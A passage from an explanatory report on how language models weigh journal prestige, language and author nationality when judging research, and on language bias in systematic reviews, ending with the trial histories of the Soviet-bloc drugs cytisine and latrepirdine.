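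Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the journal a candidate had published in affected the scores models gave far more than the candidate's university did. Four models scored invented candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants from 0 to 10. In one of the three experiments, each candidate came from either MIT or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, and had published in either *Nature* or *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, an obscure journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. The journal changed the average score by 1.94 points and the university by 0.34. Candidates from Guayaquil with a *Nature* paper averaged 7.8, while candidates from MIT with a paper in the obscure journal averaged 6.2.

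These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Howell's team never varied the journal, so they could compare the effect of affiliation only with those of gender and race. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four models that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tested. In their experiment, the journal changed its scores by 1.3 points, while the university changed them by only 0.1, which was indistinguishable from zero. A 1% penalty like the one Howell's team found could easily have gone unnoticed there.

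The effect would also have been smaller if the journals had been closer in prestige, since *Nature* and a journal that few readers have heard of are about as far apart as two journals can be. The models were judging people, and a hiring committee would reasonably count publishing in *Nature* as an achievement, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models would judge the paper itself.

In Jinadu's pilot, affiliation had a weight of only 0.03, but the models could also see the venue and the authors' h-indices, so that weight measures only what affiliation adds once a model knows the rest. Researchers at famous universities tend to have high h-indices and publish in famous venues, so a model that sees only the affiliation may use it as a stand-in for everything else.

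Scoring one paper is also a different task from choosing one of ten. A score that is 1% lower will rarely get a good paper rejected, but it can decide which of several good papers gets the only recommendation. A slight preference for prestige could therefore produce both the small penalties in Howell's audit and many of the flips in Jinadu's.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on the task. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had models play a professor who could share a paywalled paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Three large commercial models favoured people from poorer countries, while two small models favoured people from the Global North. A model that helps a researcher from a poor country get a paper might still rate her own paper lower.

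### When prestige is reasonable evidence

Affiliation carried no information in Howell and colleagues' audit, because they assigned it at random to identical papers. They argue that a model that used it was therefore biased, but the model had no way to detect the random assignment.

Outside an experiment, two trials with equally good abstracts can differ in ways the abstracts don't show. One team may have assigned patients to treatments at random while the other let doctors choose. A journal with careful reviewers will catch some of these problems, so a reader who can't check for them can reasonably have a little more confidence in the trial from that journal.

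Flip rates can't show whether a model has given prestige too much weight. Suppose two trials look equally good, and a model's credence in a result is 51% if it appeared in the better journal and 50% if it didn't. If the model has to recommend one trial, it will always pick the one from the better journal, so swapping the labels will flip its choice. A second model with credences of 90% and 20% will also flip every time. The first model treats the better journal as very weak evidence, but the second treats it as multiplying the odds by 36, which would take extraordinary evidence to justify.

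To tell these models apart, researchers would have to ask for each model's credence in a result with and without the labels. They could then compare the change in credence with how much more often results from the better journal turn out to be true. None of the experiments above did this. Citation counts and journal rankings predict reliability weakly at best in most fields where researchers have checked, so large changes in credence would be hard to defend.

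How much weight a model should give prestige also depends on the question. Jinadu's models had to find the paper that best addressed a research question, which a reader can mostly judge from the abstract. The researchers call it bias when a model uses prestige without disclosing it, but not when a user asks for highly cited work. The user with back pain wants to know whether a treatment works, so who checked the research is relevant. That becomes less relevant as the model checks more of the research itself. If it can read the full trial report and reanalyse the data, the journal's approval should add little.

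A model should also avoid counting the same advantage several times. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compared papers with similar content and found that those at general machine-learning venues received about 75% more citations than those at language-processing conferences. Citation counts therefore partly reflect the venue, and h-indices are calculated from citations. If a model marks down the Russian trials for their obscure journal, few citations and authors' low h-indices, it may be penalising them three times for appearing where few English-speaking researchers would look.

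## The same research presented to models in different languages

Even if a search hid the journals, authors and citation counts of the Russian trials, a model would still receive the text in Russian. Researchers measure language preference separately from quality by giving models the same research in two languages.

### Chinese papers scored in two languages

*Does language bias GenAI academic evaluation in humanities and social sciences?* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 1,150 Chinese papers, 50 from each of 23 disciplines. They came from a database for which more than 1,300 senior scholars select about one paper in 200. Each paper had an author-written title and abstract in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored each paper from its title and abstract, five times in each language. The models were instructed to disregard language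 and to score from 1 to 10 on four criteria, such as rigour and theoretical innovation.

GPT-4o gave papers an average score of 7.16 in English and 6.84 in Chinese, and 86% of the papers scored higher in English. DeepSeek-V3 gave averages of 6.53 in English and 7.14 in Chinese, and 82% of the papers scored higher in Chinese. Both patterns appeared in all 23 disciplines. They were no stronger in fields closely tied to Chinese culture, such as Chinese history, than in fields such as psychology, so concepts that translate badly are probably not the main cause.

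Zhu and colleagues express these gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The d is 1.10 for GPT-4o's preference for English and −0.87 for DeepSeek-V3's preference for Chinese. The minus sign only marks the direction of the preference.

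It may seem odd that DeepSeek-V3 has the smaller d when its gap is nearly twice as wide. The reason is that these figures divide by how much the gap varied from paper to paper:

GPT-4o: 0.32 / 0.29 = 1.10

DeepSeek-V3: 0.61 / 0.70 = 0.87

GPT-4o's preference was therefore more consistent, while DeepSeek-V3's was larger. The more familiar version of d, which divides by the spread of the papers' scores, is about 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for DeepSeek-V3.

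Gaps of this size can change a good paper's rank, though they won't make it look terrible. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a paper in the middle of DeepSeek-V3's Chinese ranking would drop to about the 14th percentile if it were the only one presented in English. These papers were all excellent, so their scores were close together. The same gap would move a paper fewer places among papers of mixed quality.

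### Harsher comments, higher scores

The researchers also analysed the models' comments on 135 of the papers. Criticism made up 31% of GPT-4o's evaluative remarks in Chinese and 42% in English. For DeepSeek-V3, the share was 25% in Chinese and 44% in English. This fits DeepSeek-V3's lower English scores, but GPT-4o scored the English versions higher even though it criticised them more. For one paper on world history, GPT-4o made three criticisms in Chinese and five in English, yet gave the Chinese version 6 and the English version 6.5.

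Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o softened its English criticisms with phrases such as "could benefit from". The share of hedged remarks in its comments rose from 27.2% in Chinese to 51.9% in English. But DeepSeek-V3's share rose almost as much, from 12.4% to 32.5%, and its scores fell. Another possibility is that academic reviews are usually more critical in English than in Chinese, and that both models imitate this whatever score they give. In either case, a user can't tell from the tone of a comment which version a model rated lower.

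### What else changed with the language

Nobody checked the quality of the authors' English abstracts, which may be vaguer or clumsier than the Chinese ones. Poor English would probably lower the English scores of both models, so it can't easily explain why the models prefer different languages. If the English abstracts are worse, GPT-4o's preference for English is stronger than it looks, and DeepSeek-V3's preference for Chinese is weaker.

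The instructions changed language along with the abstracts, and a model may grade more generously when its instructions are in one language than in another. That would raise every paper's score and do no harm when all the papers are in the same language. The experiment also doesn't test the situation of the user with back pain, who asks in English about documents in Russian.

It also can't show in which language a model judges better, because all the papers were good. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) had four models choose between two answers to general questions, where one answer was known to be better. Counting a tie as half right, GPT-4.1 Mini was right 78.8% of the time in English and 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek's model 90.5% and 87.8%. But when the models compared answers that differed only in language and didn't declare a tie, all four chose the Chinese version more often,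 so a model can favour a language in which it judges less accurately.

### Citing a document in Russian

*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the user's. It measured whether a model answering an English question cites the right document less often when that document is in another language.

The researchers started with 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and English documents that help answer them. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short answer to each question, citing one document per sentence. After other models checked the citations, 792 sentences remained. The researchers then gave a model the question, the documents and one of these sentences, followed by an opening bracket, and checked whether the model's most probable next token was the number of the correct document. They repeated the test after translating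 only the correct document with Google Translate, and counted any fall in accuracy as a preference for English.

Anyone can download the six models. The last column comes from an extra test in which every document was in Russian and only the question and the sentence stayed in English.

| Model | All documents in English | Only the right document in Russian | All documents in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
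| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.0% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.6% | 50.4% | 54.6% |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 48.1% | 51.7% |

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, equal to about one in eight of the citations it got right in English. Across the six models, the average loss was about 10 points for Russian and 24 for Swahili, which has far less text online than Russian. For every model, the losses were largest when the document was in the middle of the list.

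Most of the loss must have a cause other than a preference for English documents, because the models recovered only between a fifth and two fifths of it when they had no English document to prefer (last column). One possible cause is that o3 wrote the sentences from the English documents, so a sentence often shares words with the English version of a document but not with the Russian one. Ki and colleagues found that translation made no meaningful difference to how similar the documents were to the *question*, but the model was matching documents to the sentence.

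Matching across languages is not the whole problem, since that would make Russian sentences equally hard to match to English documents. When the researchers ran the test with Russian questions and Russian sentences, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 89% and 91% whichever language the documents were in. Gemma 3 27B scored 90.2% when the right document was the only Russian one and 85.1% when it was the only English one. The effect of the question's language therefore varies by model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a similar split among models that judged answers to questions in languages other than English. Some almost always preferred the English answer, while others almost always preferred the answer in the question's language.

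### Relevant Russian documents and irrelevant English ones

Ki and colleagues tested for a more worrying problem, in which a model cites an English document that doesn't answer the question instead of a Russian one that does. They used 231 questions, each with one relevant and one irrelevant Wikipedia passage, and conclude that models often cite the irrelevant English passage.

Their Russian results give this conclusion little support. Llama 3.3 70B cited the relevant passage 97.4% of the time when both passages were in English and 95.7% of the time when the relevant one was in Russian, a difference of four questions. Four of the other models lost between 1 and 3 points, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 2. The drops were larger for some other languages. When the relevant passage was in Spanish, for instance, Gemma 3 27B lost 8 points and Qwen 3 8B lost 12.

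The researchers also put the irrelevant passage in Russian and left the relevant one in English, and all six models became more accurate. Qwen 3 8B improved from 83.1% to 90.9%. Models seem somewhat more likely to ignore Russian text, which helps when the text is irrelevant but not when it is the only evidence on a treatment.

### Could bad translation explain the results?

In the main experiment, every Russian document was a machine translation of an English original. The models may have done worse because the translations were bad, not because they were in Russian.

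Ki and colleagues give reasons to doubt that poor translation explains the English advantage. An automated score of each translation's quality barely correlated with whether the model cited the document correctly. Bengali translations scored higher than Arabic ones, yet most of the models lost more accuracy with Bengali. The English advantage also remained when the researchers used a different translation system.

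But the second system's results are also evidence that translation quality can matter a great deal. Its Arabic translations had a much lower average quality score (0.31 instead of 0.51), and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on Arabic documents fell from 67.3% to 21.1%. The near-zero correlations may only mean that the automated score misses the smaller errors that affect citations.

A further experiment used questions and documents that people had written in Russian. Translating the right document into English reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 72.6% to 67.0% and Gemma 3 27B's from 77.7% to 67.0%. Ki and colleagues interpret this as a preference for documents in the language of the question. But the models did better with the untranslated document in both this experiment and the main one, so flaws in translation could explain both results.

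Only one of their tests separates the two explanations. Llama 3.3 70B answered English questions from documents in Chinese, Persian and Russian. When the Russian documents stayed in Russian and the others were in English, its citations fully supported 23.2% of the sentences that needed support. When all the documents were in English, that rose to 34.4%. The model did better with the translated Russian documents, so bad translation can't explain the gap. However, an automated grader checked the citations, and it may have been less accurate on Russian documents.

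### When the author's nationality is the only difference

A model may also react to where an author comes from, even if the text is in English. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. The models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0% to 100% under ten source conditions, including no source, "a person" and "a person from China".

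When no source was named, average agreement was usually above 90%. Naming a Chinese author lowered it for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 points on average. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14 for xAI's Grok 2, but by less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

DeepSeek Reasoner's explanations suggest why. The model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to hold the opposite view. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. In these cases, the models were apparently judging whether the opinion suited the author rather than whether it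 was well argued.

That is a strange way to judge an argument, but it may not carry over to a clinical trial, since people don't expect Russians to hold a particular view on electrical stimulation. Germani and Spitale found no anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics, and they didn't test Russian authors or scientific papers.

A trial's nationality can also be legitimate evidence. Nearly all the Russian and Soviet trials that Vickers and colleagues collected were positive, so a positive result from one deserves less weight. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the nationality study, recommends asking a model the same question twice, with and without the source. If the answer changes, the user can ask what justifies the change. A record of nearly all-positive trials could justify a modest drop in confidence, but not a drop from 85% to 0%.

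### Newer models and Russian science

No published experiment seems to have given models the same Russian-language or Soviet-era research in both Russian and English, or to have tested the strongest current models on the same scientific papers in any two languages. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, and Ki's models are smaller than the leading commercial ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had opposite preferences, so their results don't predict which language a newer model would favour.

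The closest evidence on newer models concerns the style of English papers. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native English, and another pair used more and less confident wording. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed them. More confident wording consistently led to more favorable reviews. Native or non-native style mattered much less, and its effect varied by model.

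The non-native versions were grammatical and fit for publication, so this doesn't show that models don't penalize bad English. The effect of confidence may also be partly reasonable, since a paper that hedges nearly everything may be making weaker claims. The less confident versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident ones, and they scored lower on an automated check of whether the facts had stayed the same.

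A direct test would need Russian trials of treatments whose effects later research has settled, with careful English translations. Researchers could show a model each version separately and ask how likely the treatment is to work. The difference between the two estimates would measure how much the model favors one language, and comparing the estimates with the later findings would show in which language it judges better.

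### Translating the papers first

Translating all the documents into one language prevents a model from favouring any of them for its language. Two findings support this approach. Llama 3.3 70B gave better-supported answers from translated documents, and two models were more accurate in English than in Chinese. But translation doesn't produce a neutral score. Based on Zhu's results, it would make GPT-4o more generous to a Chinese paper and DeepSeek-V3 less generous.

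Current models probably translate well enough to convey a paper's main findings. Kleidermacher and Zou (2026), in *Science Across Languages*, had GPT-4o translate six English articles into 28 languages. GPT-4o also wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about each article and answered an average of 95.9% correctly using only the translations, compared with 97.3% using the English originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 95.1% on the same translated articles, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o testing its own work. Fourteen of 15 scientists who read their own papers translated into their native languages found few or no problems with how the information came across.

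The details were less reliable. Thirteen of the 15 complained of unnatural writing or badly handled technical terms. For example, GPT-4o translated the optics term "edge coupling" into a French phrase that specialists don't use. Some translations also used different words for the same term, which could make one outcome in a clinical trial look like two.

A translation can also score well on a quiz and still be missing material. In a second test with 24 articles and ten languages, Llama 3.3 averaged 94.7%, just below GPT-4o's 95.5%. But 22% of Llama 3.3's translations and 70% of Qwen 2.5's had lost at least one equation, table or formula, compared with under 1% of GPT-4o's. In a clinical trial report, the missing table might be the one listing how many patients dropped out.

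Kleidermacher and Zou translated recent articles out of English, from neatly structured files. The user with back pain needs translations into English, and some of her sources may be scans of old print. A quiz about findings may also miss small changes that affect how much to trust a study. The Russian word *kontrol'* often means monitoring, so a careless translation could suggest that a trial had a control group when doctors had only monitored the patients. Translating "may reduce pain" as "reduces pain" could also lead a model to review the paper more favorably, given how models respond to confident wording.

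A model that relies on a translation should therefore check the passages its answer depends on against the original. For the back-pain trials, these would include those describing how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, what the comparison group received, how many patients finished and how large the effect was. This takes little extra work when there are only a dozen papers.

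## What happens when evidence reviews exclude non-English trials

Doctors and AI models can check a dozen papers one by one, but for a common treatment with hundreds of studies, they mostly rely on systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance which studies will count, search for all of them, judge their quality and summarise the results. Combining the numbers into a single estimate is called a meta-analysis. Many reviews include only studies in English, and researchers have measured what difference this makes by comparing results with and without studies in other languages.

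### Why reviewers stick to English

A systematic review can take from six months to several years, and Tsertsvadze, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *How to conduct systematic reviews more expeditiously?*, discuss restricting studies by language as one way to save time. Most reviewers who set no such limit still end up with only English studies. Rasmussen and Montgomery (2018), in *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies*, examined all 123 reviews that the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, had published by July 2016. Although only 15 reviews explicitly excluded non-English studies, just 17 included any. Those 17 included 39 non-English studies in total.

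In a questionnaire covering 47 reviews, researchers most often cited a lack of money and time as an obstacle, followed by a lack of translators. Campbell teams typically searched more than 20 databases and other sources, but they used search terms in another language in only 11 reviews. Medical reviewers behave similarly. In a sample of 300 reviews from Cochrane, the best-known producer of medical reviews, 27% explicitly excluded non-English studies and 15% included at least one.

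Lifting the language limit on a search is also less useful than it sounds, because English-language databases leave out many journals from certain countries, as *"No language restrictions" in database searches* (2005) points out.

### Successful trials go to English journals

An English-only review might make treatments look better than they are, because researchers in non-English-speaking countries tend to publish their positive results in English. Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997), in *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, compared 40 pairs of trial reports. Each pair had one report in German and one in English, with the same first author and published at about the same time. The main result was statistically significant in 62% of the English reports but only 35% of the German ones. Assessors who didn't know who had written the reports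 rated the two groups as similar in quality.

German researchers have since largely stopped publishing trials in German, but Chinese researchers still use both languages. In *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2020) found journal articles for 470 of 891 registered drug trials. Of the positive trials, 85% appeared in English, compared with 62% of the negative ones. As a result, 75% of the English articles were positive, but only 46% of the Chinese ones.

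Someone who read only the English articles would think three quarters of the published trials had succeeded, when the true share was 69%. The error is modest because most of these trials were in English. It could be much larger elsewhere, since the researchers' unpublished count suggests that Chinese-language journals may have published as many as 44,000 trials in 2016. PubMed, the free search engine that includes MEDLINE, had only 22 of the 102 Chinese-language articles in their sample.

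### Weaker trials with larger effects

When reviewers include non-English trials, those trials tend to make the treatment look better. In *How important are comprehensive literature searches and the assessment of trial quality*, Egger, Jüni and colleagues (2003) collected 159 meta-analyses based on thorough searches in all languages. Fifty of these included both kinds of trial, with 485 in English and 115 in other languages. More than half of the non-English trials were in German or French.

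| | English trials | Non-English trials |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of participants | 116 | 88 |
| Statistically significant result | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Adequate concealment of allocation | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Blinding | 66.5% | 46.9% |

Concealment means that the people enrolling patients could not tell which treatment the next patient would get. Blinding means that patients and doctors, or at least the person assessing the outcome, did not know which treatment each patient had received. The figures for both cover only trials in Cochrane reviews, and the difference in concealment could be due to chance.

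On average, the non-English trials showed effects 16% more beneficial, with a plausible range of 3% to 26%. Weaker methods may explain this. An earlier study of 250 trials found that those without clearly adequate allocation concealment exaggerated effects by 30% to 40%.

Removing the non-English trials seldom changed a review's conclusion. The estimate moved by less than 5% in 29 of the 50 meta-analyses, and none of the 50 gained or lost statistical significance at the usual 5% level. In 16 of the other 21, the treatment looked less effective without the non-English trials.

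This doesn't necessarily contradict the study of German pairs, because the two studies made different comparisons. The German study compared where the same author sent successful and unsuccessful trials. The later study compared trials by different authors in many countries, and it could include only trials that reviewers had found.

Jia and colleagues argue that such studies capture only a fraction of the language bias, because most reviewers search only English databases. That would explain the contradiction if those databases mostly indexed positive non-English trials, but Jia's own data suggest the opposite. English databases had indexed 27 of the 102 Chinese-language articles, and only 9 of those 27 were positive, compared with 38 of the 75 they missed. These numbers are small, but they make differences in trial quality the more likely explanation.

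The 2003 study also included 153 unpublished trials, meaning those that had appeared only in places such as conference abstracts, theses and books, or not at all. Of these, 19% had significant results, compared with 30% of published trials. Their effects were on average 7% less beneficial, though that difference could be chance. Researchers often leave a trial unpublished because its results were disappointing. An inventor who prints his own manual has a motive to publicize good results, so these findings are no reason to trust the manual.

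### Conventional and complementary medicine

Moher, Pham and colleagues (2003), in *The inclusion of reports of randomised trials published in languages other than English*, studied 130 reviews, about a fifth of them on complementary medicine, such as hypnosis for migraine. They measured the effect of language as a ratio of odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For conventional treatments the ratio was 1.02, with a plausible range of 0.83 to 1.26. For complementary treatments it was 1.63 (1.03 to 2.60), meaning they looked less effective when the non-English trials were excluded. At that ratio, a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome with those trials included would appear to cut them by only about a fifth without them.

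Moher and colleagues describe this as bias from excluding the non-English trials, but it could equally be bias from including them, if those trials exaggerate the treatments' effects. The comparison shows that including them changes the result, but only large, careful trials of the same treatments could show which result is right. Egger and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2003, although they had only four meta-analyses of complementary medicine and the contrast with conventional medicine could be due to chance.

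*Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* (Mheissen, Spineli and colleagues, 2024) also found signs of larger effects in non-English work. It examined 174 reviews, in which under 4% of the included studies were not in English, and only 14 meta-analyses were suitable for a comparison. The non-English studies showed effects that were larger by 0.29 standard deviations, with a range from 0.63 larger to 0.05 smaller. The article gives a p-value of 0.37 for this difference, but that range implies about 0.09, so the evidence is weak, though not as weak as the printed p-value suggests.

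### Why the answer varies by field

Excluding non-English trials can't matter much in a field where nearly everyone publishes in English. In the 2003 study by Egger and colleagues, the non-English share of trials ranged from 10% for tobacco addiction to 36% for rheumatology and orthopaedics, and was 41% for complementary medicine. Researchers have traditionally studied complementary treatments in countries where English is not the first language, so an English-only review may leave out work by the people with the most experience of a treatment, who may also be its keenest supporters.

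However, a large share of non-English trials does not always change the result. In rheumatology and orthopaedics, the specialties closest to back pain, the non-English trials showed almost exactly the same effects as the English ones. In cardiology, where only 13% of the trials were non-English, those trials showed effects 22% more beneficial than the English ones. These figures each come from a few meta-analyses, so some of the variation between fields is probably due to chance.

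Researchers who write in different languages may study different things. *Ignoring non-English-language studies may bias ecological meta-analyses* compares Japanese-language and English-language research on two topics. For wildlife in rice fields, the difference in results disappeared after the researchers accounted for the kinds of species and landscape studied. A reader who saw only the unadjusted results might have wrongly attributed that difference to the quality of Japanese research. For the lifespan of leaves, a difference remained after similar adjustments.

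### "Non-English" is too coarse a category

Journals vary widely even within one country. Fung (2008), in *Chinese journals*, counted around a thousand biomedical and health journals in mainland China, while MEDLINE indexed only 82 mainland journals of any kind. Some are national journals that publish the best Chinese work in their field. Others serve a single province, or mainly print the research of the university that owns them. A model can't tell from the language alone which kind of journal published a Chinese paper.

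Comparisons of quality by language also disagree. *Adherence to published standards of reporting* (1998) found no difference between 32 German and 89 English reports of placebo-controlled trials, and Moher and colleagues found only minor differences between English and eight other languages. In their 2003 study, Egger and colleagues found less blinding in non-English trials, but also inadequate or unclear concealment in 64% of the English ones. A model that treated English as a mark of quality would accept most of those trials. It would do better to check each paper for concealment and blinding.

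For the user with back pain, the bigger problem is that hardly any of these trials were Russian. The non-English trials in the two large studies from 2003 were mainly in French and German, and those in the orthodontic reviews were most often in Chinese, Portuguese and German. Even "Soviet" would be too broad a category, because later Western trials supported the earlier findings for one Soviet-bloc drug, cytisine, but not for another, latrepirdine.

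### How much one positive trial can show

As with the Russian and Soviet trials, when nearly every trial in a literature is positive, one more positive result is weak evidence that a treatment works, whatever the language. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the trials test treatments that work and 95% of all trials are positive. Even if every trial of a working treatment is positive, 90% of the trials of useless treatments must be positive too. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100/90, which means a positive result is at most 1.11 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't.

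If only 70% of trials are positive, as few as 40% of the trials of useless treatments need to be positive, and the ratio can reach 2.5. In general, where *w* is the share of tested treatments that work and *p* is the share of trials that are positive:

maximum likelihood ratio = (1 − *w*) / (*p* − *w*)

This holds only if *p* is greater than *w*. Otherwise there is no maximum, because it is possible that no useless treatment ever got a positive trial. The next table shows how much the maximum depends on the assumed share of treatments that work.

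| Share of treatments that work | 70% of trials positive | 85% positive | 95% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 25% | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 75% | no limit | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 90% | no limit | no limit | 2.00 |

Even the ratio of 2 at the bottom right adds little, because a reader who thinks that 90% of the treatments work starts with a credence of 90%, and the ratio raises it only to about 95%. Whatever the value of *w*, a positive trial can multiply the reader's credence by at most 1/*p*. When 95% of trials are positive, that is about 1.05, so a credence of 50% can rise to at most 53%. When 70% are positive, it can rise to at most 71%.

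English-language journals have this problem too. Egger and colleagues' 2003 report describes a survey in which 95.6% of articles in psychology journals reported significant results, as did 85.4% in three medical and public health journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If half of the hypotheses were true, a significant result would be at most 1.10 times as likely for a true hypothesis as for a false one in the psychology journals, and at most 1.41 times as likely in the medical and public health journals.

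If authors choose the language purely by the result, a positive trial should leave the reader with the same credence whether it is published in Chinese or English. Only 46% of the Chinese-language articles in Jia's figures were positive, which could be mistaken for a reason to trust a positive trial in Chinese more. A positive result does have a higher likelihood ratio in the Chinese articles, but the treatments in them are also less likely to work, and this lower prior probability cancels the higher ratio.

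The limit applies to a reader who knows only that a trial was positive. If the paper shows that the trial was large and blinded, with properly concealed allocation, the reader can instead use the share of similar trials that were positive. That share may be much lower than the share for the whole literature, in which case a positive result counts for more.

Negative trials can also be far more informative than positive ones. Suppose that 98% of trials of working treatments are positive and 92% of trials of useless ones are, which still averages 95% if half the treatments work. A positive trial then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 in favor of the treatment, but a negative trial is four times as probable if the treatment is useless as if it works. It would take about 22 independent positive trials to cancel out one negative trial. A model that has found a dozen positive Russian papers should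 therefore search next for a negative one.

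## Two drugs from the Soviet bloc: cytisine and latrepirdine

The back-pain method may never get a large independent trial, but two other treatments from the Soviet bloc have each had one. In those trials, cytisine, a plant compound, helped people stop smoking, but latrepirdine, an allergy drug that had seemed to help people with Alzheimer's disease, did not work.

### Cytisine before the large trials

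Cytisine comes from the seeds of laburnum, a common garden tree. A Bulgarian manufacturer began selling it in 1964 under the name Tabex, and smokers across Eastern Europe used it for decades to quit. Few Western doctors had heard of it. No company can patent the natural compound itself, so companies stood to earn little from running the trials that Western regulators require.

Nicotine activates receptors on brain cells, which releases dopamine and makes smoking rewarding. Cytisine attaches to the same receptors but activates them only partly, which eases cravings in someone who has stopped smoking. It also keeps nicotine off the receptors, so a cigarette is less satisfying if the person lapses.

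The largest early trial, published in East Germany in 1971, gave 1,214 smokers cytisine or a placebo. Two years later, 21% of the cytisine group said they had stopped smoking, compared with 13% of the placebo group. Nobody checked these reports with breath or blood tests. In 2006, the Swiss researcher Jean-François Etter reviewed ten studies of cytisine, mostly old and from Eastern Europe. Only three had a placebo group. Etter found that cytisine raised the odds of quitting by a factor of about 1.8 after three to six months, but he considered most of the studies poor by modern standards.

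The best evidence for cytisine in 2006 came from a different drug, varenicline. Pfizer chemists had developed it using cytisine as the starting point, and it partly switches on the same receptors. Varenicline roughly doubled long-term quit rates in large trials, and US regulators approved it that year.

### Cytisine in large trials

Robert West, a British psychologist, and Polish colleagues published the first large modern trial of cytisine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011. They gave 740 smokers in Warsaw either the drug or a placebo for 25 days. A year later, 8.4% of the cytisine group had stayed off cigarettes, more than three times the 2.4% in the placebo group. Breath tests supported participants' reports that they hadn't smoked.

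The American company Achieve Life Sciences then tested a higher dose for longer in two trials, ORCA-2 (810 smokers) and ORCA-3 (792). All the participants were in the United States. According to Achieve Life Sciences (2026), they had smoked for an average of 36 years, and about 42% had already tried varenicline.

| Trial and length of treatment | Abstinent in last four weeks of treatment: cytisine | Placebo | Still abstinent at week 24: cytisine | Placebo |
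|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-2, 6 weeks | 25.3% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| ORCA-2, 12 weeks | 32.6% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 4.8% |
| ORCA-3, 6 weeks | 14.8% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| ORCA-3, 12 weeks | 30.3% | 9.4% | 20.5% | 4.2% |

The company that hopes to sell the drug paid for both trials, but the Warsaw team had already found a similar benefit without its funding. In a large trial of 2,472 smokers with tuberculosis in Bangladesh and Pakistan, however, 32.4% quit for six months with cytisine and 29.7% with a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The drug may have had less to add in that trial because everyone also received counselling, and a new diagnosis of tuberculosis is a strong reason to stop smoking.

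A further result needs more caution. In October, Achieve Life Sciences (2026) reported on smokers and vapers who had not quit in an earlier ORCA trial and then took cytisine for a year. Of those who had received the placebo in the earlier trial, 39% had quit by the end. The new study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have quit without the drug.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve cytisine in June 2026, as Reuters' *US declines to approve smoking-cessation drug* (2026) reported. The agency's objection concerned manufacturing. A model with information only about the refusal could easily give a user the mistaken answer that cytisine doesn't work. On 9 November, the company still described the drug as investigational. It is unclear whether the company has resubmitted its application.

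### Latrepirdine's success and failure

Soviet regulators approved latrepirdine, also called Dimebon, as an allergy drug in 1983, and doctors gradually replaced it with better ones. Russian researchers later tried it in 14 people with Alzheimer's disease. All of them knew they were taking the drug, and they seemed to improve.

The American company Medivation then paid for a proper trial. Researchers at 11 Russian sites randomly assigned 183 patients to latrepirdine or a placebo for 26 weeks, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who got which. The main outcome was the ADAS-cog, a test of memory, language and other mental abilities on which a higher score is worse. According to Brucki's summary, *A novel use for an old drug* (2008), the latrepirdine group improved by about 2 points while the placebo group worsened by more than 2. The latrepirdine group also did better on all other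 outcomes, including daily living and behaviour, and still did so after a year among the 134 patients who continued.

*The Lancet* published the trial in 2008, with the American neurologist Rachelle Doody as first author. Pfizer soon agreed to pay Medivation $225 million up front for a share in the drug. Brucki called latrepirdine promising but wanted a larger trial in other countries.

That trial included 598 patients in several countries, and in 2010 it found no significant benefit for cognition or overall condition. Wang, Ferruzzi and colleagues (2011), in *Preclinical study of dimebon on β-amyloid-mediated neuropathology in Alzheimer's disease*, called the contrast with the Russian trial unexpected and very hard to explain. Another trial, which added latrepirdine to the standard drug donepezil, also failed.

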